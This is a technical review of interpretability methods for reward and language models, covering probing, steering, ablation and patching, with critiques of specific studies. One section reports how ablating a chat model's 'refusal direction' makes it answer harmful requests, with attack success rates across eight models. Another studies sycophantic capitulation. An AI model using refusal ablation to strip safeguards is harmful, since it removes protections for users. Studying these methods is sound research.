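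The other combinations are all possible, and most have several explanations that regression and probing cannot distinguish. Interventions often can, because the explanations predict different changes in the score. In the table below, a "clean" direction changes only the attribute, which well-matched pairs can approximate. A "mixed" direction comes from ordinary responses and includes whatever varies with the attribute. In "balanced" responses, the attribute is unrelated to quality and other influences on the score. The predictions assume that the direction found is reasonably clean and that the edited hidden states are realistic enough for the network to process normally.

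| Pattern | Possible cause | What steering or ablation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Positive slope and positive alignment with the reward head | The model rewards the attribute. | Steering along the clean direction raises the score. Ablating that direction flattens the slope on balanced responses. |
| | The attribute accompanies something else that the model rewards. | Steering along the clean direction does nothing. Ablating the mixed direction creates a penalty on balanced responses. |
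| Slope, but controlled rewrites have no effect | A correlated attribute produces the slope. | Steering along the clean direction does nothing, and steering along the correlated attribute's direction changes the score. |
| | The rewrites barely change how the model represents the attribute. | A larger push along the clean direction changes the score. |
| | A side effect of rewriting cancels the attribute's effect. | Once the analyst separates the two directions, steering along them changes the score in opposite ways. |
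| Decodable, but no slope | The attribute is encoded but not used. | Neither steering nor ablation along the clean direction changes the score. |
| | The model uses the attribute, but a correlated attribute offsets it. | Steering along the clean direction changes the score. Ablating that direction makes a slope appear. |
| | The attribute helps on some prompts and hurts on others. | Steering at an earlier layer raises some scores and lowers others. At the final hidden state, a linear head responds identically on every prompt. |
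| Slope, but not decodable | The relationship is weak, or the probe had too few examples. | Adding the difference in means from the regression's own responses changes the score by the size of the slope. |
| | The probe read the wrong layer or token. | Steering where the probe read does little, and steering at the last token's final hidden state changes the score. |
| | The probe's examples show a different form of the attribute. | A direction from the regression's responses changes the score, and one from the probe's examples may not. |
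| Slope and alignment have opposite signs | The two datasets contain different forms of the attribute, such as padding and useful detail. | Steering along the padding direction lowers the score, and steering along the direction from detailed answers raises it. |
| | A least-squares probe tilts away from a correlated concept that the model rewards. | Steering along the probe's vector lowers the score, and steering along the clean direction does not. |
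| | The model penalises the attribute but rewards something correlated with it more strongly. | Steering along the clean direction lowers the score. Ablating that direction makes the positive slope steeper. |

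## What steering and ablation can establish

Observing a network is not generally enough to determine what an edit to its hidden states would do, as Guo and colleagues proved, so researchers make the edit and measure the result. But the result can settle a disagreement between a regression and a probe only if the edit changes the intended concept and little else, and leaves the network in a state it could have reached without the edit. Most of the evidence on how often edits meet these conditions comes from language and vision models.

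### Sufficiency and necessity

Steering tests sufficiency, meaning whether adding a concept direction is enough to change the output. Ablation tests necessity, meaning whether the output depends on the direction or component being removed. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and computes the rest of the second run with that activation in place. If the output moves towards the first run's output, the component carries some of the difference between the two inputs.

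A component can be sufficient to change a reward model's score without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose two components each detect flattery, and the score falls by one point if at least one of them is active. Switching one on in a neutral response lowers the score, so each is sufficient. Ablating one in a flattering response changes nothing, because the other is still active, so neither is necessary. If the score fell only when both were active, each would be necessary but not sufficient. Ablating either one would raise the score of a flattering response, but switching on just one would leave a neutral response's score unchanged. Patching can test for sufficiency by copying a component's activation from the flattering run into the neutral one, or for necessity by copying it the other way.

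Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that steering and ablation gave completely different results for some concepts in a small artificial network whose concepts were known in advance. The network had stored some concepts in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along one line. Sparse autoencoder features cannot be negative, so a feature on such a line was active for one concept and stayed at zero for its opposite. In five pairs, ablating the feature had no effect on the opposite concept because the feature was already at zero, but steering along the same line changed that concept strongly. When an ablation has no effect, the reason may therefore be the feature rather than the concept.

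### Decoding and use come apart

The idea of testing a probe by removing what it reads goes back to a study of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, fitted linear probes for grammatical properties to BERT's final hidden states. They projected the states so that those probes had nothing left to read, fitted new probes to the result, and repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicted words from the altered states. As a control, the team removed the same number of random directions. The results, in percent except for the number of directions, were:

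| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
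| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

Probes located the starts and ends of phrases far better than guessing, yet removing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Removing part-of-speech information did make them worse, and by much more than removing random directions. Removing information about grammatical roles cut accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random did almost as much damage, so the drop is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles.

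Comparison with random directions can't show whether the procedure also removed other properties that correlate with the target. To check this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, about the same as with identical retraining but no removal, which suggests that the procedure removed little else of importance.

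A finding that a concept is "unused" also applies only to the task tested. In this experiment, BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the team hid them, removing the directions that encode the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the chat model Gemma-2-9B to answer factual statements falsely, with "True" or "False", and took an existing truth probe that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to the feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but 88 of the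 100 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the model's preference was most sensitive.

Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The order was the same on statements not used to rank the features, although the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

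The truth direction still affected the model's answers, since ablating all of it flipped 18.1% of them. The team also chose 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's output, which depends on how active a feature is as well as on its alignment. Ablating these flipped 17.6%, even though the selection used no information about the model's answers. Ablating the features with the highest sensitivity alone flipped only 5.4%. So the probe contained information about what the model used, but its weights alone were a poor way to identify the features that affected the answers.

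The ablation also did not make the model honest. In one run, it flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features pushed the model towards answering "True" whether or not the statement was true.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten shapes and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode from its hidden states and what affected its answer. The network gives each image patch its own hidden state and computes the answer from another, the CLS token, which gathers information from the patches through attention. In one experiment, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second only the square. At the middle layers, copying the square's hidden state from the first image into the second changed the count from 1 to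 2, although the square was in both. That hidden state must have carried some information about the total, but linear probes decoded the total poorly from such states. In the final layers, probes decoded the total from these states with over 90% accuracy, but patching them had no effect. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

The second mismatch arises because the model doesn't use the shapes' hidden states after the last attention step. A reward head likewise uses only the last token, so a concept that a probe finds at any other token of the final layer cannot affect the score. The CLS token contained the count from the middle layers on, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding new information to it from the image patches.

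Failure to decode can also reflect a weak probe. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined directions that make a language model carry out a task. Some of them worked at layers where the model's own output layer could not decode the answer from the hidden state. A small nonlinear probe could decode it in five of ten such cases. A clear separation between the hidden states of two groups of examples also does not guarantee that steering will work. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two groups were and how well steering produced the behaviour.

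### Directions that carry more than one concept

An intervention can change a model's output without acting through the intended concept. A first check is to repeat the edit with random directions of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used this control and two stricter ones across 109 steering settings. In one, the researchers shuffled the examples' labels before computing the direction. In the other, they scaled random directions until they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. The real directions shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the shifts from all three controls stayed near zero.

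Such controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. They do not show that a direction contains only one concept, because a direction that mixes two concepts differs from a random one just as much as a direction for a single concept does. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested directions built from multiple-choice questions. Their average effect, relative to random directions of equal length, was 4.94 with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed. A direction for the behaviour alone would have had the same effect in both cases, and the effect of a direction for the label alone would have reversed. The zero average suggests that the directions contained both.

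The remedy is to test the direction on held-out data that separates the concept from the features likely to accompany it, as the reversed labels do. A less demanding version of this test can be run before any intervention. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, checks whether a probe still works, without refitting, on inputs altered to change the concept. Steering with a direction that fails this check is unlikely to change the concept alone.

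Ablation raises the same problem. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found directions that predicted a medical language model's failures, but steering along them did not correct those failures. Erasing the directions lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, which the paper attributes to overlap between the directions and the computation required for the task.

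A wider ablation removes more of the target concept but also more of everything else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures this trade-off. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target concept, selectivity is how well it preserves other concepts, and reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. An intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

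### States the network never produces

Even a clean direction can push a hidden state to a place no real input reaches. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found this with all three common methods they tested, including edits along a difference in means. Patching can also do this, even though it uses natural activations. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

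An unnatural state can change the output through a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show how. Its input has four entries, and three units each add up some of the entries and replace negative totals with zero. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive, and to class B otherwise. There are two natural states in each class. The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the class B states has these effects:

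| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first state (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second state (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first state (0, 0, 1, 0), after steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second state (0, 0, 1, 1), after steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both class B states into class A, but through different units. The first state changes entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates, and the second changes through unit 1, which class A inputs also activate. The output alone does not distinguish the two cases. A silent unit may also have no visible effect in one context and change the answer in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend repeating an intervention in several contexts and reporting how far the edited states lie from natural ones.

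The distance between edited and natural states has some value as a warning. In an artificial classification task, Grant and colleagues fitted interventions on one set of classes and tested them on another. This distance explained 73% of the variation in how accurately the interventions transferred. But a large distance is harmless if it lies along directions that the rest of the network ignores, and even a small change can activate a unit that would otherwise be inactive.

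By default, Nadaf's library flags a patched activation if it lies more than 2 units from the average natural activation, after scaling each direction by its natural variation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, normally distributed natural activations typically lie about 64 units from the average by this measure, so the default threshold would flag nearly everything. A better threshold would be based on the distances of held-out natural activations.

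Silent units are a danger at every layer of a reward model before the final hidden state. The final hidden state avoids this problem because the reward head is linear and has no silent units.

### Other pathways that compensate

Ablation can understate a component's role because later layers may compensate for its absence. Suppose a component adds 2 points to an output, and when a researcher removes it, a later component adds 1.5 points more than before. The output falls by only 0.5 points, so the removed component appears to play a minor role. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model recalling facts, another increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation across ordinary text after the removal of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention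 layer. The compensation was imperfect and varied from head to head.

Networks contain components that push against the current output, and removing what they oppose can weaken that push. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls these components counterweights. This weakening may be a simpler explanation for some apparent repair. Under either explanation, the change in output after an ablation doesn't equal what the ablated component contributed in the intact network.

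Later layers can also rebuild a concept from the nonlinear traces that linear erasure leaves. After Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered them with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. So if ablating a concept at an early layer has no effect, a researcher should fit a new probe on a later layer before concluding that the network doesn't use the concept. The researcher can also ablate the direction at every layer, so that no later layer can write along it again.

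A concept's direction may also change between layers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 language models and found an average cosine of only 0.285 between a concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where it formed. Ablating the later direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66%, compared with 0.07% for random directions. This separation is a distance between hidden states, so reducing it doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed.

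Henry's study also shows why a test of layer choice should include other layers of similar depth as a control. Ablating at the point where the direction settles worked better than ablating at the layer of greatest separation in 69% of cases, but it beat ablating at other layers of similar depth in only 53%, no better than chance.

### Too small and too large a dose

The conclusion of a steering experiment can depend on the size of the edit. Jayabahu steered the model that reward training had taught to lie to rivals, using the probe direction that recovered the truth perfectly. At four steering strengths, the largest being 8.6% of the typical length of a hidden state, the model told the truth in none of 1,000 conversations. But it had not told the truth before steering either, so the test would have missed any effect too small to change an answer. A continuous measure, such as the gap between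 the model's preferences for the two answers, could have detected a smaller effect, and a reward score is already continuous.

A researcher can learn more by varying the steering strength and by both adding and subtracting the direction. If the direction works as intended, the effect should at first grow steadily with strength, and it should reverse when the direction is subtracted. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) did this with a direction for explaining things by analogy. Adding it raised the model's ratings for analogies and subtracting it lowered them from 3.22 to 2.41, while random vectors of the same length had no effect.

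Ablating more features does not always produce a larger effect. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of the features shared by the probe and the model, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126, because the last features added pushed the answer the other way. Testing only the largest set would have shown a weak effect.

A strong intervention may stop a language model from producing sensible text. Tiwari and colleagues therefore checked that every answer was still "True" or "False". With free text, a researcher needs a separate test for repetition, because automatic judges can misclassify broken output. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) gave 120 broken outputs to two standard safety classifiers. One labelled 1.7% of them harmful, and the other labelled 98.3% harmful. The two classifiers largely agreed on coherent text from the same model.

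### Ablation that removes what all states share

Dang and Ngo investigated why removing the "refusal direction" from a chat model sometimes makes it answer harmful requests, sometimes does very little, and sometimes destroys its output. They found that all three results occur because standard ablation measures a hidden state's position along the ablated direction v from zero, while a model's final hidden states cluster around a mean far from zero. If v points partly along that mean, ablation removes a large component from every state, including those unrelated to refusal.

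For example, suppose ordinary requests have the hidden state (10, 0) and harmful ones (11, 1). The difference in means is (1, 1), and ablating it moves both states to (5, −5). It does remove the difference, but it also moves the ordinary state a long way. Centered ablation first removes the part of the direction that lies along the ordinary mean:

v′ = v − (v·m)m, rescaled to length one,

where m is a vector of length one that points towards the mean of the ordinary states. Here v′ = (0, 1). Ablating it leaves (10, 0) alone and moves (11, 1) to (11, 0).

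Dang and Ngo compared standard and centered ablation on eight chat models. In Llama-3.2-3B, 86% of answers to harmful requests still opened with a refusal after standard ablation, compared with 19% after centered ablation. In Gemma-2-9B, standard ablation reduced half of the outputs to repetition, and centering cut this to 1%. But on six of the eight models, centering changed the rate of successful attacks by at most 2.6 percentage points. Centering mattered most where the direction overlapped strongly with the shared mean, which a researcher can check before editing the model.

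An alternative keeps the original direction and removes only a state's deviation from the ordinary average. In the example, this moves (11, 1) to (10, 0). It removes more of the difference than centered ablation does, but on the three models with the largest overlaps it also rewrote more of the answers to harmless requests, by 39 to 46 percentage points.

The derivation applies only to the last layer of a language model. At a reward model's final hidden state, removing a shared mean changes every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons between responses. At an earlier layer, removing the mean could affect everything that later layers compute.

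### Several checks in one experiment

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, combined several of these remedies. They looked for a direction behind capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models from the Qwen and Llama families up to 568 trivia questions and objected to each answer in four ways, such as expressing doubt or citing an expert. On some questions, a model switched to a wrong answer after one objection but kept its correct answer after another. They used these questions to compute the difference in means between switching and holding within each question, so that differences in question difficulty would not be mistaken for the difference between switching and holding.

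Under criteria set before data collection, a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of its calculation and had to beat directions computed from shuffled labels. Only the three models with 7 billion parameters or more had a direction that passed. As a positive control, the same procedure found a direction for whether the user had objected at all, with an AUROC of 1.000 in every model. Broken code therefore doesn't explain the failures in smaller models, but a control this easy doesn't prove that the procedure could find a subtle concept.

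The researchers then ablated the direction at every layer and counted switches on held-out questions. One of the three models was there because its direction had failed the bar, so ablating it should have done nothing:

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Switches before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
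| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ablation prevented about a quarter of the switches. Noncommittal answers do not explain this reduction, since their share fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%. In the Llama model, 13% of the outputs were repetitive both with and without ablation, so repetition cannot explain the lack of an effect.

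Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction is causal. Three models are too few to establish this, and the negative control is weaker than they suggest. The control's interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, so the failed direction may have had the same effect as the successful one. The control also came from a different model. Ablating random directions in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would have tested more directly whether any comparable edit makes that model resist pushback.

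The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objection. Each question received each type of objection only once, so a switch and a hold on the same question always followed different types. The researchers computed a separate direction for each type, and these all pointed partly the same way, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.50 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The direction is therefore unlikely to reflect wording alone, but it could still do so in part.

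The experiment tested ablation only at full strength and did not test steering. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that a direction which reduces capitulation when removed should increase it when added. Until someone tests this, the result is evidence that one model's capitulation partly depends on the direction, but it doesn't show whether the direction is enough to produce capitulation.

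## Do internal readings predict causal effects in reward models?

An internal reading is a number computed from a network's hidden states without changing them, such as the cosine between a concept direction and the reward head. Researchers have rarely compared such readings with interventions in reward models. Nadaf made the widest comparison in the April 2026 study that introduced the reward-lens library, and found that a component's measured contribution to the score did not predict how much altering that component changed the score. But the comparison covers only three preference pairs per model, and part of the mismatch probably comes from how the library patches responses of different lengths.

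### Splitting a score among 64 components

Nadaf studied the first-generation Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, and ArmoRM. Both have 32 layers with two steps each, attention and feed-forward, which makes 64 components. Apart from the final rescaling, the score splits into

r = w·e + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b.

Here e is the last token's hidden state before the first layer, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of layer l's attention and feed-forward steps. Component attribution treats each term as one component's contribution to the score. For a preference pair, the analyst subtracts the rejected response's terms from the preferred response's to see how much each component contributes to the gap in score.

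By this measure, the score comes mostly from the end of the network. Nadaf applied the method to 200 RewardBench pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In both models, the last layer's feed-forward step was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each category. In Skywork, the lists of top contributors overlapped by 82% to 100% between categories. Because the method finds mostly the same steps for safety as for helpfulness, it reveals little about how the model handles either.

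A related reading multiplies w by the hidden state after every layer, not just the last. In Skywork, the gap between the two responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it reached that point 64% to 78% of the way through, with much more variation between pairs. Nadaf concludes that Skywork forms its preferences late. However, if an earlier layer encoded the preference along another direction, this reading would miss it until later layers turned it towards w.

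To test attribution, Nadaf patched the components one at a time in the first pair of each kind, copying each component's activations from the rejected response's run into the preferred response's run. Nadaf then ranked the 64 components by the size of their contribution and by the size of their patching effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

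| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Ordering the individual components by contribution gave a very different result from ordering them by patching effect. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the feed-forward steps of the last three layers made the largest contributions (5.60 points for the last layer, 1.90 for the second-to-last and 0.91 for the third-to-last), but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the feed-forward steps of the first two layers (30.31 and 11.53 points) and the first attention step (6.09 points). On the correctness pair, attention steps in the middle layers had the largest effects, between 13 and 16 points.

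Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for attribution, so patching every pair in the study would have taken about two weeks per model. The p-values, as low as 0.0002 for the Skywork helpfulness pair, are calculated across the 64 components, so they are evidence that the relationship on that pair was unlikely to be chance, but not that other pairs would give the same result. Nadaf acknowledges this and still considers the overall conclusion robust, since none of the six tests found a strong positive rank correlation. The conclusion is fair as a warning against relying on attribution, but six tests on three pairs per model cannot establish a typical correlation.

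Such gaps also occur outside reward models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.097 between patching effects in one robot-control model and a gradient-based estimate of those effects.

### Why attribution and patching disagreed

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy. On this account, other pathways compensate when a late component changes, but nothing downstream can compensate for damage to an early layer.

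Early layers can have their large effects without redundancy, because every later layer works from their output. An early component can therefore affect the reward even if it adds nothing along w. Suppose the first layer detects that an answer is wrong, and the last layer turns this into a penalty of 3 points. Attribution assigns all 3 points to the last layer, although patching either layer would remove the penalty.

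Redundancy also can't explain the result for the last layer, because no component comes after its feed-forward step to compensate. Replacing that step's output at the preferred response's last token with its output at the rejected response's last token would change the score before rescaling by exactly the difference between the two contributions. Attribution and patching should therefore nearly agree in that layer.

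A likelier cause is that the library copies activations position by position from the start of the text and stops at the end of the shorter one. If the prompt and preferred response have 120 tokens together, and the prompt and rejected response have 90, the library replaces only the activations at tokens 1 to 90 of the preferred run. The reward head reads token 120. Patching the last feed-forward step would therefore have no effect, however much that step contributes, because no attention step follows it to carry the change to token 120. Patching the components just before it would tend to have small effects, since few attention steps remain after them.

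If the preferred response is shorter, the patch reaches that response's last token but inserts an activation from the middle of the rejected response. The result still doesn't correspond to attribution, which compares the last tokens of both responses.

This way of copying may also inflate the effects of early layers. Where the preferred response has "Paris", the rejected one may have "the" at the same position. Patching the first feed-forward step then combines part of the processing of one word with the embedding of another. The network never produces such states on ordinary text, and later layers may respond to them unpredictably. The effect sizes suggest that something like this happened. Patching the first feed-forward step changed the score by 30 points, while the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs was 6.4. A patch that completely turned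 one response into the other would typically change the score by about the size of that gap.

On the library's download page, Nadaf advises users to explore with attribution and then check important claims by patching. This advice is sound if the patches swap comparable activations. Controlled rewrites with the same number of tokens would help, as would patching only the last token in the last layer. The last-layer patch would then test the code, because its result is known in advance.

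### Opposite signs for length, confidence and agreement

Nadaf also tested the two models with small sets of controlled rewrites. The longer responses gave the same content in three to four times as many words, the confident ones replaced hedged wording with an authoritative tone, and the sycophantic ones agreed with a false claim instead of correcting it. Nadaf reports each effect as Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. On Skywork, d was −1.13 for length, −2.08 for confidence and −5.82 for sycophancy, so the model scored the shorter, hedged and non-sycophantic responses higher on average.

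The internal results point the other way. Nadaf computed difference-in-means directions for six concepts, and all six had positive alignment with Skywork's reward head:

| Concept direction | Related rewrite test (d) | Alignment | Steering slope | Slope ÷ alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Sycophancy, −5.82 | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | Length, −1.13 | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
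| Helpfulness | none | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | none | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | Confidence, −2.08 | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | Confidence, reversed | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

This apparent conflict between the model's behaviour and its internals probably comes from a difference between the two sets of examples. The library computes these directions at the final hidden state by default. There, the alignment of a difference in means has the same sign as the gap in average score between the two groups of examples used to compute it. The final rescaling could change this only if the hidden states in the two groups differed considerably in size. The verbose examples used for the verbosity direction therefore probably scored higher than the concise ones, while the padded responses in the length test scored lower. Anyone with the examples could check this by scoring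 them.

The confidence and hedging directions have alignments of 0.261 and 0.245 with w, so the hedging examples are not just the confidence examples with the labels swapped. If they were, the two directions would be exact opposites and their alignments would have opposite signs. Both directions must contain something else that the model rewards, such as general quality. Subtracting one direction from the other removes whatever they share equally and, with w scaled to length one, leaves an alignment of only 0.261 − 0.245 = 0.016. If the two directions are at right angles, their difference has a cosine of about 0.011 with w, which is within the range that chance would produce.

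A shared component would also explain why all six alignments are positive and of similar size. Another of Nadaf's results supports this explanation. The library computed separate directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity from preferred and rejected responses, and in Skywork these had pairwise cosines of 0.534 to 0.917. If the concept examples also paired a better answer with a worse one, each concept direction would contain the same general preference. A concept's specific effect could then be zero or negative while its alignment stayed positive.

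For agreement, Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards agreeing with a user who is right and penalises flattery. This is plausible because the sycophancy test used only false claims, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models favoured correct suggestions much more often than wrong ones. But it doesn't explain why hedging and confidence align equally, so the shared component still explains the whole pattern better.

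The rewrite tests are also too small to be conclusive. The length test used three pairs, and the confidence and sycophancy tests used two each. Paired t-tests give p-values of at least 0.19 for length, 0.21 for confidence and 0.08 for sycophancy. The d for sycophancy is large mainly because the two differences were similar. Drops of 0.40 and 0.51 points would give a d of about −5.8, and drops ten times as large would give the same d. With far more data, Fein and colleagues found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in high-quality reward models.

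ArmoRM doesn't show the same pattern. Its confidence direction had an alignment of 0.062, and d for confidence was +2.40. Its verbosity direction had an alignment of −0.052, but the length test showed almost no effect (d = −0.02). Agreement was again the exception, with a positive alignment (0.074) but a negative effect for sycophancy (d = −11.92). ArmoRM's alignments are hard to interpret because they use an averaged stand-in for w.

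### Steering that repeats the cosine

Nadaf then steered along each concept direction by adding a vector of length one, multiplied by values from −2 to 2, to the last token's hidden state. The steering slope in the table is the change in score per unit added. On Skywork, the score changed almost linearly with the amount added, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents the concepts linearly.

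The last column of the table shows that slope divided by alignment is nearly the same for all six concepts, between 2.82 and 2.95, which suggests a simpler explanation. At a linear reward head, the steering slope is always the cosine multiplied by the length of w. The final rescaling changes this factor, but for a given response it changes it by about the same amount for small edits in different directions. The paper's appendix confirms that the library computes concept directions at the final layer by default and adds them at the layer they came from. Only the rescaling and the reward head come after that layer. The small differences between the ratios could come from the rescaling and numerical rounding.

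The steering test therefore adds almost no evidence beyond the cosine. A random direction would also have produced a nearly straight line, with a slope of about 2.9 times its cosine. The test does confirm that the code applies the edit correctly. But a positive slope for verbosity doesn't show that Skywork rewards length, because steering along a direction that mixes length with quality adds both.

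On ArmoRM, the ratio varies from 0.046 to 0.10, probably because the cosine uses averaged weights, while steering changes the score the model computes with the weights for each prompt. Steering is therefore more informative here about the effect of an edit, but it can't show whether the direction represents the intended concept.

Steering Skywork at a middle layer, with directions computed there, would be a more informative test because a direction's cosine with w would not determine the result in advance. The examples would also need to separate the concepts from quality. For instance, an analyst could pair each answer with a hedged version of itself and steer along the difference.

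### Features at earlier layers

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to intervene before the final layer. An early example is *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a blog post about a reward model built on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The project trained autoencoders on six layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. Ablating every feature separately would have taken a lot of compute, so the project used gradients, an internal reading, to estimate each feature's effect on the score. It then ablated the 300 features with the largest estimates to measure their actual effects.

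One feature responded to the phrase "I don't know". Removing it raised the score of a response containing the phrase from 4.79 to 6.02. The competing response's score didn't change, because the feature was inactive there. Other features responded to repeated text, web addresses and exchanges of thanks. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and removing four related features reduced the gain.

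Ablation seldom closed the whole score gap between two responses, even when the project removed several related features together. The features may have captured only part of what the model had learned about a phrase, or the responses may have differed in other ways that the model rewarded, such as punctuation. Some features that affected the score seemed to represent film titles and famous people, but the project couldn't use those interpretations to write text that changed the score as expected.

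A reader asked whether the method was better than looking at high-scoring responses, guessing what they had in common and editing new responses to test the guess. The project team replied that features can reveal when an edit accidentally changes something else the model rewards, as when someone shortens a response and also removes its final full stop. This is a sensible way to combine the methods, but *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* did not compare it with editing alone. For web addresses, a simple count would probably have been enough, since another reader found 940 training pairs in which only the rejected response contained "https://" and 199 in which only the preferred one did.

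Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, then fitted autoencoders with 16,384 features three quarters of the way through the networks. To find promising features, they computed

s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C),

where a⁺ and a⁻ are a feature's total activation over the preferred and rejected responses, and C is the average of a⁺ + a⁻ across features. The constant keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated how closely the highest-ranked features related to safety, and the team kept 32 with the top rating.

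They then multiplied one feature's activation by five. GPT-4o had described this feature as responding to refusals and to text that discourages violence and other harmful behaviour. The average score of preferred responses rose by 1.04 points on 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 on 20 ordinary chat pairs. In one safety pair, the preferred response's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94, while the rejected response's score stayed the same.

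This is better causal evidence than Nadaf's steering, because a quarter of the network lay between the edit and the score. For this feature, the contrast between preferred and rejected responses correctly predicted the direction of the effect. Multiplying an inactive feature by five leaves it at zero, so the small change on chat pairs mainly shows that the feature was rarely active in chat. Testing whether it would also raise chat scores would require adding the same amount of it to chat and safety responses. Shi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they did not compare the feature with others of similar strength.

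A feature's description may also fail to predict its effect. Shi and colleagues list one feature among those more active in rejected responses, which they associate with unsafe behaviour. Yet GPT-4o described this feature as emphasising the avoidance of harmful content and the promotion of respect, consent and safety. The sign of the contrast and the description imply opposite effects of amplifying the feature, and only an intervention could decide between them.

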